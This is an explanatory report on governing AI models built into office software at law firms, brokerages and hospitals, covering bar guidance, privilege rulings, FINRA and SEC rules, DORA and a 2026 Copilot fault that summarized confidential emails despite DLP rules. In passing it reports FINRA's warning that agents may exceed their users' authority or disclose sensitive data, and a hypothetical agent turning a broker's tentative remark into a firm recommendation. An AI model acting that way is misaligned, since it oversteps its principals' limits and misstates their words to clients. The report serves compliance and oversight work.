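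If a firm could not finish its review by mid-May, the sensible choice was to turn off Anthropic's models and reconsider later. Its lawyers could still edit with OpenAI's models, and Microsoft let administrators change the setting at any time. But anyone already using Claude elsewhere in Copilot would lose access to it.

### What the professional rules require

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization, publishes model rules that states adapt and adopt. Lawyers must follow their own state's version.

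Rule 1.1 requires competence, and the ABA's commentary says this includes keeping up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers to reveal information about a client's case unless the client gives informed consent, the work implies permission, or an exception applies. It also requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorized access to that information. Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require partners to supervise other lawyers, staff and outside services, so even a partner who has never used Copilot must make reasonable efforts to ensure that associates use it properly.

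The ABA applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. The opinion requires lawyers to get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a "self-learning" tool, one that learns from what users type. Such a tool might reveal one client's facts in an answer to someone else, possibly a colleague whom the firm is supposed to keep away from the case.

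A client's consent is valid only if the lawyer explains why the tool would help, what information it would receive and how others might use that information against the client. A general sentence in the engagement letter, the contract between firm and client, is not enough. The lawyer must also understand the tool's terms and privacy policy, with an expert's help if necessary.

A firm probably does not need client consent on this ground to use Claude in Word, since Microsoft's contract allows Anthropic to use the text only to provide the service. But the firm can know that only if somebody has read the contract. A later passage of the opinion also mentions the consent requirement without limiting it to self-learning tools, so a cautious firm might ask for consent anyway. Even if consent is not required, a lawyer must answer a client who asks about AI, and may have to raise the subject if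 an AI tool's output will influence an important decision in the case.

### Newer guidance on agents and built-in AI

State bars have mostly applied existing duties to AI agents. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) states that AI does not create new ethical duties and that the existing ones apply equally to solo lawyers and large firms.

The most useful document for a firm whose software defaults have changed is the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which replaced a 2023 version. The bar's ethics committee notes that tools lawyers already use often contain unlabeled AI. Because these systems change "through updates or model changes," the committee considers periodic reassessment part of the duty of competence.

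The committee does not say how often to reassess. Microsoft sometimes adds several models in a week, and no firm could review each one thoroughly. A firm could reasonably keep the full review for major changes, as a hospital would, and test smaller ones on a few sample documents.

California is stricter about agents. A lawyer there must not let an agent send client information outside the firm without appropriate safeguards and human review, or file anything in court without a lawyer's approval. A lawyer who selected "Don't ask again" in Copilot Cowork for client correspondence would have trouble showing that a person had reviewed each message. The committee also expects lawyers to limit which files an agent can reach, because a badly configured one could carry confidential information from one client's case into another's.

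In February, Oregon's bar addressed a narrower use, agents that talk to prospective clients on a firm's website. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) reports that the bar's answer was "Yes, qualified." Lawyers must understand how the tool works and protect confidential information. That is difficult because the agents described in Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion No 2026-208* (2026) can create further agents without human input once they have a goal.

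New York City's bar association has issued an opinion on meeting software that records, transcribes and summarizes calls. The Law for Lawyers Today (2026) warns that careless use of this software could compromise confidentiality and privilege.

A British immigration case suggests how easily a lawyer can use built-in AI without meaning to. Lindsley, Keith and Blundell (2026), in *UK and R (on the application of Munir) v Secretary of State*, questioned a solicitor, Tahir Mohammed, who had cited a case that did not exist. Mohammed first told the tribunal "unequivocally" that he had not used an AI model. After checking his browsing history, he could find no explanation other than AI, and his best guess was that he had clicked on "AI Mode" in a Google search. When the judges tried Google's AI themselves, it named several different panels of judges for the same nonexistent case.

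Mohammed's firm had a policy against using AI for legal arguments, but he could break it by clicking the wrong part of a search page. He was still responsible, because he had not checked the citation. The judges added that a supervisor who fails to catch a junior colleague's invented cases is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check his own work.

Supervision cannot prevent every error by a supplier. After Copilot summarized confidential emails when it should not have, LawFuel's *Microsoft's Copilot AI Read Your Confidential Emails* asked whether a firm has met its obligations if the supplier's code bypasses the firm's safeguards. A firm that had tested its settings and kept a record would have a stronger case that it had met them than one that had relied on the supplier's description.

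### When the client has said no

Large companies often send their outside lawyers written guidelines on billing, staffing and security. Some of these guidelines now forbid generative AI, require lawyers to tell the client when they use it, or allow only named tools. The State Bar of California says lawyers must follow such instructions, so a lawyer who ignores them risks professional discipline as well as a contract dispute.

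The Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, offers a sample AI policy for firms. It requires the lawyer in charge of a matter to check for restrictions before anyone uses an approved AI tool for the client. These restrictions may appear in the engagement letter or come from rules the client has to pass on, such as a state government's conditions for its contractors. The policy also lets clients opt out of AI.

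That check works when a lawyer starts using a new tool. It can easily miss a change to a tool the client has already approved. Suppose a bank allowed its law firm to use Copilot in 2025, on condition that the firm gave notice before any new company received the bank's documents:

1. On April 30, 2026, the firm's IT manager reads Microsoft's notice about Word. The bank's guidelines are in a partner's files, and the IT manager has never seen them.
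2. In mid-May, Claude becomes available in Word. Nobody at the firm has changed a setting.
3. An associate opens a loan agreement, selects Claude and asks for a shorter version of one clause. She knows that the bank has approved Copilot.
4. Copilot sends text from the agreement to Anthropic, and the firm has broken its promise to the bank.

The associate chose a model from a menu her employer had given her, and may reasonably have thought she was only choosing a style. Whether the firm broke its agreement with the bank, and when, depends on what it had promised. If the bank had approved "Microsoft 365 Copilot" without conditions, the firm would probably have complied. If the bank had required notice before any new company *could* receive its documents, the firm might have been in breach before the associate opened the file.

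Bloomberg Government's *How to Keep AI From Upsetting Counsel–Client Harmony* describes a similar but hypothetical dispute, in which a client discovers that its lawyers used AI on a memo and the firm replies that it was only for formatting. A real client might well move its work to another firm without suing, so such disputes could be more common than they seem from court records.

Firms can reduce the risk by keeping a searchable list of clients' AI restrictions and giving it to whoever reads the supplier's notices. They can also ask clients to approve a type of arrangement, such as any model whose provider is barred from training on the documents, so that each new model does not need separate permission.

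Courts impose restrictions too. In a lawsuit, each side hands over documents under a protective order, which limits what the other side may do with them. Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes two orders from March. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a Kansas court banned public AI tools for every document the parties exchanged, including those that were not confidential. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court allowed confidential documents in an AI tool only if the provider's contract:

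- forbids it to store or use the material to train or improve its model;
- forbids it to disclose the material to others unless the service depends on it and they accept equally protective terms;
- lets the party have the material deleted on request.

A firm working under the Colorado terms would have to check that Anthropic's obligations were as protective as the order required. The deletion condition could also rule out the advanced Claude models that require data retention. The other side in the lawsuit may enforce these terms, even if the firm's own client is happy for it to use Claude.

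### Does the material stay privileged?

Privilege is narrower than confidentiality, and a court may have to decide whether it exists. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting or giving legal advice. Showing a privileged letter to an outsider can waive the privilege, which means losing it.

A separate doctrine protects work product, the material that people prepare for a lawsuit. This protection is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege, because courts usually find a waiver only if someone discloses the material to an opponent or makes it much easier for an opponent to get. The difference explains much of the apparent conflict among the 2026 rulings.

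| Ruling | Who had used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Heppner*, federal court, New York, February | A criminal defendant, without his lawyers' direction | Neither privilege nor work-product protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court, Michigan, February | An employee suing without a lawyer | Work-product protection |
| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court, Colorado, March | An employee suing without a lawyer | Work-product protection, but he had to name the tool |
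| *Tate v. Legacy*, Texas Business Court, June | A party with lawyers | Work-product protection for genuine work product |
| *Assini v. Hayward*, New York state court, June | A defendant without a lawyer | Work-product protection, and no subpoena to OpenAI for his account |

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, had used Claude to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defense, which FBI agents seized at his home. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, let prosecutors read them because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and he had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Anthropic's privacy policy for the service he used allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to others, including regulators. Rakoff also held that Heppner waived any privilege in information from his lawyers when he typed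 it into Claude.

Rakoff wrote that Claude's not being a lawyer "alone disposes" of the privilege claim, so Heppner's claim would have failed even if he had used a business account. Direction from his lawyers might have changed the result, since Rakoff allowed that Claude could then arguably count as a lawyer's agent, as an accountant hired by a law firm sometimes does. National Law Review is therefore too hopeful about the consumer privacy terms when it argues that the decision depended on those terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and that changing either fact changes the analysis.

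The June rulings reached the opposite result. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes *Heppner* as a "lone outlier" that the civil courts have confined to its facts. According to ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, the Texas judge went further and expressly disagreed with *Heppner*. Texas protects material prepared "by or for a party," so the protection did not depend on a lawyer's involvement. The judge still made the party identify every document from the other side that had gone into ChatGPT.

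These rulings help a firm preparing for trial more than one drafting a merger agreement. The four civil courts protected work product, which covers preparation for a lawsuit, but most merger documents are not prepared for a lawsuit and so depend on attorney-client privilege. *Morgan* is somewhat encouraging for these documents. Sterne Kessler's *AI Privilege and Discovery in View of Heppner and Morgan* notes that the court questioned whether using a public AI platform necessarily destroys confidentiality for privilege purposes.

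None of the five cases concerned a lawyer editing a client's document under a business contract, though the British tribunal came closer. Mohammed had also put client emails and government decision letters into ChatGPT, and Lindsley and colleagues wrote that this placed the documents in the public domain, breached confidentiality and waived privilege. But they said "closed source" tools "such as Microsoft Copilot" could summarize documents without these risks.

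The judges' distinction is sensible, although their wording is loose, since ChatGPT is not open source and does not publish what people type. But they were not deciding a dispute about Copilot, and they issued the decision on November 17, 2025, seven weeks before Anthropic's models came under Microsoft's contract. A British firm should not treat one approving sentence as a ruling on every model that Microsoft has added since.

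### Is it just another cloud service?

Lawyers have kept client files on other companies' computers for years without losing privilege. One argument is that if Microsoft can store a letter of advice, it can also have an AI model shorten the letter, provided every company involved has a contractual duty to protect it. The New York judge in *Assini* made a similar comparison with cloud storage, and the Michigan judge in *Warner* called AI programs "tools, not persons." Quinn Emanuel's *A Tool-Based Framework* (2026) also places AI platforms within existing privilege doctrine. Akin Gump recommends closed business systems for legal work but advises firms to check what the provider keeps.

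Rakoff rejected the comparison with online word processing. He wrote that using a word processor does not make a document privileged, and that privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship" with a professional who is subject to discipline. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* also objects that an AI system is more than a tool because a person converses with it.

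The cloud comparison is the better argument for a lawyer who edits advice in Word. The letter is already privileged because of the trusting relationship between lawyer and client, so the lawyer needs only to avoid losing the privilege. A contract that forbids training and disclosure is good evidence of care. Heppner, by contrast, was trying to create a privilege in a conversation that did not include a lawyer.

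The same business account gives much less protection to a client's employees. A sales manager might ask Copilot whether a pricing plan breaks competition law without ever contacting the company's lawyers. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* (2026) warns that using a confidential internal system does not by itself make such a conversation privileged, because the conversation may fail the other tests. Law firms could tell clients this, since clients' employees can use Copilot as easily as the firms' own lawyers can.

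The comparison also does not account for the Claude models that require data retention, which have different terms from the rest of the product. If a firm has enabled those models, a lawyer could change which terms apply by choosing a different model. Firms should therefore read the terms for each group of models and turn off any models whose terms they have not reviewed.

Small firms have less help with that reading. Diab (2026), in *Can Small-Firm Lawyers Use AI Without Compromising Client Confidentiality?*, describes Canadian lawyers who find ChatGPT and Claude useful and fairly cheap but do not know whether they may upload client documents. The Colorado court imposed its conditions while acknowledging that they would exclude most free and low-cost tools. A sole practitioner who already pays for a business edition of Copilot may be better off using it with Anthropic turned off than pasting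 a client's contract into a free chatbot.

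## Brokerages: supervising agents built into suppliers' products

Professional rules largely leave law firms to decide how to supervise AI, but brokerages in the United States have less freedom. Securities rules set out who must review messages to customers, what the messages may claim and how long the firm must keep them. These rules still apply when an AI agent writes the message.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokerages, writes many of these rules and inspects firms for compliance. According to *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report, the rules are "intended to be technologically neutral" and apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, has its own rules, including the main ones on record-keeping.

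### What the rules require

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a brokerage to have written procedures and a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The procedures must include how a registered principal, a manager qualified to supervise, reviews business emails. The firm can review a sample chosen according to risk, but opening an email does not count as reviewing it. The firm must also record who reviewed an email and when.

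Rule 2210 requires communications with the public to be fair and balanced, without false or exaggerated claims. A principal generally has to approve a message before it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm can review a message to 25 or fewer after sending it.

SEC Rule 17a-4 requires brokerages to keep the business communications they send and receive for at least three years, regardless of which program sent them.

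Some of these rules may change. In the full 2026 report, FINRA (2025) described a broad review of its rulebook and expected many changes over time. A firm should check the current wording before writing procedures for an agent.

A brokerage remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier, as FINRA reminded firms in a 2021 notice on outsourcing. FINRA can discipline the brokerage over an email that a supplier's agent sent, but normally has no authority over the supplier.

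Rule 3110 deals with supervising people, so it doesn't fit agents well. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post for FINRA, Ruppert observed that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. They may also lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes. A broker who hears about a client's divorce in a meeting knows not to mention it in an email copied to the client's father. The firm has probably never written that down, and an agent may not work it out.

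### FINRA's 2026 and 2027 reports

FINRA's 2026 report, published on December 9, 2025, was the first to discuss the risks of agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warned that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, disclose sensitive data, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached a result. FINRA also listed matters that firms might consider.

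A year later, FINRA was more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) describes the safeguards FINRA suggested in its 2027 report, published on December 7, 2026.

| Subject | 2026 report | 2027 report |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Consider how to monitor the agent's access to systems and its handling of data | Give the agent narrow access |
| Limits | Consider how to restrict its behavior and decisions | Keep it out of systems for trading, payments and account changes |
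| Records | Consider how to track its actions and decisions | Keep detailed activity logs |
| Shutdown | No specific suggestion | Make clear who can shut the agent down |

The 2027 suggestions are more useful to a firm that has just found an agent in its office software, because the firm can compare each one with the product's settings. Copilot Cowork, for example, starts with access to everything its user can open, rather than with narrow access.

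Ruppert's list of agents that firms were exploring includes some that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. FINRA's advice on trading systems fits these agents poorly, because they need a trading system to do their job. It makes more sense for general office agents, which rarely need to trade and could do a lot of damage if they did.

FINRA stated in the 2026 report that it was creating no new requirements, and Almazora describes the 2027 safeguards as suggested practices. But a firm that ignored these suggestions might struggle to persuade an examiner that its supervision was reasonably designed. DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) says FINRA also expects firms to revise their written procedures where necessary as their use of technology evolves. An agent that arrives in an update changes a firm's technology even if nobody at the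 firm chose it.

In 2026, FINRA suggested that firms store prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used, and when. This is harder with a supplier's agent than with one the firm built. Microsoft, for example, changed Copilot's default model more than once that year, so a brokerage should ask whether the supplier's logs record which model produced each answer. Without that record, the firm may be unable to find out later whether a run of bad emails began with a new model.

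Almazora also reports that 25% of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. The SEC counts roughly 3,184 brokerages under FINRA, according to Almazora's *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026), so about 800 firms had reported using it. The true number is probably higher, since a firm that has not noticed the AI in its email program would not have reported it. The figure covers all generative AI, so it does not show how many firms use agents.

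### Do brokerages know what their suppliers' AI does?

PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations* reports that, according to FINRA, many firms used AI built into suppliers' platforms, often without understanding in detail how it handled data, trained on prompts or stored outputs. It also reports that firms did not consistently reassess the risk when suppliers updated models or added features. If FINRA's examiners found this, it would be official evidence that brokerages are losing track of software they have already approved.

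FINRA's observations in its chapter on generative AI come from a survey of firms and contact with other regulators. The chapter has no findings from inspections, which FINRA normally puts under their own heading. The most common use of generative AI it reports is summarizing documents and extracting information from them. In its advice, FINRA mentions suppliers only once, when it suggests that firms assess whether their cybersecurity programs cover suppliers' use of generative AI.

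PYMNTS may have reported some of FINRA's suggestions as findings. For example, FINRA suggests tracking model versions, while PYMNTS reports that examiners saw gaps in version control. The 2026 report also has a separate chapter on third-party risk, which is worth checking for this claim before citing it. Without support from that chapter, the claim rests only on PYMNTS's account.

The claim is still plausible. In August, Shaw (2026) wrote in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms had clear policies on human oversight or on how suppliers should handle cybersecurity. The Australian interviews also offer some support, but neither source shows how common the problem is among brokerages.

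### When a meeting-notes tool starts sending email

In 2025 a brokerage approves an AI tool that records client meetings and summarizes them for the broker. A year later the supplier adds an agent that can draft and send follow-up emails. The table follows the tool through a meeting with a client about her retirement savings.

| What happens | Main rule | What the firm should have on file |
|---|---|---|
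| The supplier adds the agent | Rule 3110 | The revised written procedures and the earlier version |
| The tool records and summarizes the meeting | Regulation S-P, the SEC's rule on protecting customer information | The summary, if staff send it to one another for business |
| The agent drafts an email | Rule 3110, for the firm's control of the tool | No clear duty to keep an unsent draft, though FINRA suggests storing outputs |
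| The agent sends the email to the client | Rules 2210 and 3110 | The email, and a record of the review if a principal checks it |
| The email recommends a fund | Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's standard for recommendations to retail customers | The information the firm collected from the client and gave her, and who is responsible for the account |
| The client replies, "Yes, go ahead" | Rule 3110 | The reply, and a record of the order if the broker places one |
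| The agent sends the same email to 40 clients | Rule 2210 | The email, and the name of the principal who approved it beforehand |

The brokerage is most likely to make a mistake when the agent arrives. Nobody has sent anything yet, so a supervisor who checks the archive sees nothing new, and the firm's procedures still describe a tool that takes notes.

In the meeting, the broker said that a bond fund might be worth a look, but the agent writes, "We recommend moving your savings into a bond fund." Dropping the "might" turns a passing remark into a written recommendation, and the firm needs a reasonable basis for believing that it is in the client's best interest.

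Brokerages already archive their email, but whether the archive captures an agent's message depends on how the agent sends it. The archive should include messages sent through the firm's mail system, but it may not include text messages or emails sent from the supplier's servers. The SEC has fined many brokerages for failing to keep business messages that employees sent from personal phones, so firms have good reason to take such gaps seriously. A brokerage can check for a gap by having the agent send a test message and looking for it in the archive.

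The broker's approval of a draft does not replace supervision under Rule 3110. A principal still has to review correspondence. If she reads 5% of the 2,000 emails her branch sends each week, she reads 100. If the agent doubles the branch's output, she has to read 200 or review a smaller share. It might be better to sample the agent's emails separately, but she can do that only if the archive shows which ones it wrote.

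The client also mentions that she has moved. An agent with access to account records could update her address, saving the broker the work. FINRA's advice to keep agents out of systems for account changes is sound here. FINRA warned in the 2026 report that fraudsters use AI to imitate investors' voices and persuade firms to change access to the investors' accounts. If an agent could update addresses, a fraudster might only need to join a call and mention a new one.

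The firm must also decide who can stop the agent. A principal who spots a bad email at five on a Friday may be unable to turn the agent off, because in most office software only an administrator can change that setting. The firm could give her access to the setting, or let the agent send messages only while an administrator is on duty.

Most brokerages would do best to let the agent draft emails but block it from sending them, if the supplier offers separate controls. The broker would then send each email from her usual account, where the firm's archive and review process already apply. This would add a few seconds per message. The firm would still need to update its procedures to cover the drafts.

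### What SEC examiners will look for

The SEC also examines brokerages. On October 23, 2026, it announced its priorities for the fiscal year that had begun that month, including brokerages' supervision, cybersecurity, the protection of customer information and "super intelligence" (SEC, 2026).

The last item is only a new name for what most people call artificial intelligence. *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) explains that an executive order of September 29 directed federal agencies to use it. A compliance officer who searches the priorities for "artificial intelligence" could wrongly conclude that the SEC has lost interest in the subject.

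According to the law firm MoFo, which Hunter cites, the SEC's previous priorities emphasized what firms claimed about their use of AI, while the new ones give more weight to protection against AI-enabled threats, such as phishing and faked voices. The SEC did not mention agents in its announcement, but it said the priorities were not exhaustive, and an agent that emails clients clearly raises questions about supervision.

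MoFo also expects examiners to test whether firms' programs under Regulation S-P work in practice. The SEC amended the regulation in 2024 to require a program for detecting and responding to unauthorized access to customer information, including procedures for notifying the people affected. Larger firms had to comply by December 3, 2025, and smaller ones by June 3, 2026.

The amended regulation also requires a brokerage to oversee suppliers that handle customer information and to make sure they report a breach to the brokerage within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. If the notes tool runs on another company's AI model, that company may be the first to discover a breach. The brokerage should therefore find out whether the model company has to tell the supplier about a breach promptly, and which of them keeps the recordings.

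The notes tool could also cause trouble during the examination itself. WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026) reports that the SEC released a new examination handbook on October 1. Hunter notes that in the handbook, SEC staff say they do not consent to AI notetaking tools in meetings. FINRA also prohibits firms from recording its calls and meetings. Some notes tools automatically join every meeting on a user's calendar and might record an examiner, so a brokerage should exclude meetings with regulators before an examiner calls.

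### How the EU regulates technology suppliers

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has regulated the use of technology by banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since January 17, 2025. Like American brokerages, these companies remain responsible for technology they buy. DORA also regulates their contracts with suppliers and lets European authorities oversee the most important suppliers directly.

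In November 2025 the authorities named Microsoft's Irish company and the cloud businesses of Google and Amazon among the suppliers they consider critical. The authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and penalize those that refuse to cooperate. FINRA has no comparable power over the company that makes a brokerage's email program.

Each financial company must keep a register of its contracts for technology services. An American brokerage with a similar register would at least have a list of products to check for new agents.

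DORA gives companies more protection when a service supports a "critical or important function". The contract must then give the customer the right to inspect the supplier. The supplier must also give notice and wait before making a material change to its subcontractors for that service. The customer can object, and can end the contract if the supplier makes the change anyway. If the customer doesn't object within the notice period, the supplier may go ahead, so overlooking the notice has the same effect as agreeing, much as with Microsoft's default settings.

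These stronger protections would often not cover a notes tool, because the financial company decides which functions are critical or important and could reasonably leave meeting notes off the list. The tool would still appear in the register, but the company would not have DORA's right to object to a new AI subcontractor.

DORA mainly covers keeping services secure and running. Other EU rules govern whether an investment firm's emails to clients are fair. An American brokerage must also follow detailed rules for client emails, but it gets advance notice of an agent that writes them only if the supplier offers it or the brokerage has negotiated for it.

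## When the safeguard failed: Copilot and confidential emails

Hospitals, law firms and brokerages rely on settings to keep AI assistants away from their most sensitive text. On January 21, 2026, Microsoft customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labeled confidential, even though they had written data loss prevention (DLP) rules to stop it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

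### How a label is supposed to stop Copilot

A sensitivity label is only a marking, and by itself it may change nothing for Copilot. Something else has to act on it.

One possible safeguard is a label that encrypts an email or file and sets what each reader may do with it. Copilot normally shows a user text from an encrypted item only if she has the right to copy that text, which Microsoft calls the EXTRACT right. The person who applied the encryption always has this right, so Copilot can still give a lawyer the text of emails she encrypted herself.

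The other possibility is a DLP rule written for Copilot, which works roughly like this:

1. An administrator writes a rule that Copilot must not process anything labeled "Confidential".
2. A lawyer labels an email about a merger and sends it. A copy stays in her Sent Items folder.
3. A week later she asks Copilot Chat what she has told the client about the merger. Copilot searches material she can open and finds the email.
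4. The rule matches the label, so Copilot answers without using the email's text. It may still list the email as a source.

The Microsoft 365 for IT Pros blog post *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with an email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

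The email rules were fairly new when customers reported the fault. Microsoft announced them in June 2025 and later gave September as the end of the rollout. They cover only emails sent since January 1, 2025, so Copilot could summarize an older confidential email even when the rules worked correctly.

Copilot's DLP protection is also off by default. Microsoft turned on the Copilot app and Claude for most customers but left them to set up this protection themselves. That is reasonable, since Microsoft cannot know which labeled files a firm wants to keep from Copilot. But a hospital that labels its files carefully may assume that the labels are enough. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns that a file can be labeled "Highly Confidential" even when no Copilot rule covers it.

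### The same label in different apps

Even with a rule in place, the protection depends on where the text is and which part of Copilot is working with it. Microsoft documents these differences:

| Text or tool | What happens |
|---|---|
| Labeled file open in Word, Excel or PowerPoint | A DLP rule disables the Copilot features that use the file |
| Calendar invitations | DLP rules for Copilot do not cover them |
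| Teams meetings and chats | Copilot does not recognize the labels that protect them |
| Files in a labeled Teams or SharePoint site | The files do not inherit the site's label |
| Encrypted page open in the Edge browser | Copilot can use the text even if the user has no right to copy it, unless the customer also uses DLP in Edge |
| Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel | DLP rules cannot stop it from summarizing labeled files |

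Administrators can also configure a label to stop Office programs from sending a file's text to Copilot. Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, a digest of a report in The Register, quotes Microsoft's warning that the text "remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios", including Teams and Copilot Chat. A lawyer could therefore find that Copilot won't work on a contract in Word but will summarize it in Chat, even when the setting is working as designed.

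In 2026, Microsoft extended this setting to more features in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Administrators can see and change it only through PowerShell, a command-line tool, according to *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026). The setting also turns off text predictions and some of Outlook's own DLP checks.

Administrators also can't assume that a file without a label is unprotected. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* found that Copilot treated some unlabeled files as protected, apparently because a separate policy blocked downloads from the site where they were stored.

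### What Microsoft disclosed

Microsoft issued its advisory 13 days after the first reports, on February 3. It blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels. Other folders did not appear to be affected.

The failure was worse in these folders because the DLP rule was often the only barrier to Copilot there. The user had normally written the emails herself, so even if she had encrypted them, the encryption would not have stopped Copilot.

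The fix began to reach customers in early February, and Microsoft contacted some affected users to check that it worked, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries*. Microsoft was still distributing the fix on February 10. It expected to finish by February 24 and promised another update that day.

CPO Magazine dates the first public attention to February 18, four weeks after the reports, but some customers knew earlier. On February 12, Banerjee (2026) asked about the fault on Microsoft's support site in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*. The blog Microsoft 365 for IT Pros wrote about it the next day. The blog's tenant was on the affected list, but its writers, who also write a reference book on the product, had not noticed until a reader's comment alerted them.

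In the statements quoted by the press, Microsoft did not say how many organizations were affected. It was also unclear when the summaries began. Office Watch's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Read Confidential Emails Without Permission* dates the bug to January 2026, but that may only be when customers first reported it. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros wanted a post-incident report that would say whether the error had always existed or came in with a later change. A hospital checking old records would have a few weeks of Copilot use to examine if a January update caused the error, but would have to go back to the summer of 2025 if the error dates from the first release of the email rules.

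### The NHS's part

The Register cited a copy of Microsoft's notice on the support portal of the UK's National Health Service (NHS), so the NHS had passed the warning on, as a large customer should. The copy is not evidence that Copilot summarized any patient's details.

The fault did raise a problem for the NHS's guidance to staff. *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), issued in February for the NHS's shared email and office service, states that Copilot can access everything staff have permission to view except documents labeled "Official Sensitive". The policy mentions documents, not emails, but a nurse could easily take it to cover both. It also allows staff to use Copilot for clinical administration that involves sensitive information.

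NHS England does not expect Copilot to use extensive patient data, because Microsoft 365 is not a clinical system, but it says this depends on how each organization uses the software. A hospital whose consultants discuss referrals by email would have more to check than one that keeps such discussions in the patient record.

Responsibility was also divided. Under the policy, NHS England is the data controller for the service's configuration, and each hospital is the controller for the data it enters. Accenture, a consulting company, is the processor, and Microsoft works under it as sub-processor. A hospital that wanted to know whether the rule had failed for its staff would probably have had to ask NHS England, which might have had to ask Microsoft.

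The NHS expanded its use of Copilot despite the fault. *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff* (Constantin, 2026) reported the expansion in June, which followed a trial in which 30,000 people reported saving 43 minutes a day.

### Who saw what

Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Its spokesperson added that access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

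Microsoft says Copilot summarized users' own emails for them but did not show those emails to anyone else, and there is no public evidence against that. If a doctor asks Copilot about a patient and it summarizes an email she wrote last month, she learns nothing she could not have found in her Sent Items. Showing that email to a colleague in another department would have disclosed the patient's information.

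TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* argues that Copilot presumably also read incoming messages, because sent replies often contain the whole thread. That increases the amount of text involved but does not change who saw it, since the user had received those messages too.

An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), claims that the fault "led to privacy breaches". The known facts don't support a claim this firm, and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

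Microsoft's claim that its policies remained intact is much weaker. The rules were still in the customers' settings, but Copilot did not follow them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls Microsoft's reply "technically true" and beside the point, because the customers had decided that the AI should not process this text at all.

TechRepublic is right about the rule's purpose. A law firm may have written it because a client forbade generative AI, and that client would hardly be reassured to hear that only its own lawyer saw the summary. A lawyer who believes that Copilot leaves out confidential emails may also paste its answer into a memo for a wider audience without checking where each sentence came from.

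The direct harm was therefore probably small for most customers, although the control failed completely in the two folders. The blog Microsoft 365 for IT Pros took a calmer view than much of the press, concluding in *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* (2026) that Microsoft had been slow to acknowledge the fault but quick to fix it.

### Was it a breach that had to be reported?

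A hospital or law firm could not answer this from Microsoft's notice. It needed facts about its own tenant:

- **Did it have a rule?** If it had only labeled its emails, Copilot was working as the settings allowed, and the firm had a different problem.
- **Which emails did Copilot use?** Microsoft's audit log records that a user interacted with Copilot but leaves out the prompt and the answer. Investigators have to get those through eDiscovery, the legal search tool, provided the organization's retention rules have not deleted them.
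- **Did anyone else see an answer?** The user may have forwarded it, or an assistant may have been working in her account.
- **Was the processing itself allowed?** The hospital has to check its business associate agreement (BAA), and the law firm its clients' instructions and any court orders.

The log may also be unreliable. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* reports that Copilot drew criticism in September 2025 over a glitch that allowed false audit logs.

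Under HIPAA, a use or disclosure of protected health information (PHI) that the Privacy Rule does not permit counts as a breach unless the hospital shows a low probability that the information was compromised. To show this, the hospital must consider how sensitive the information was, who received it, whether anyone viewed it and how far the hospital has reduced the risk. The hospital must notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it.

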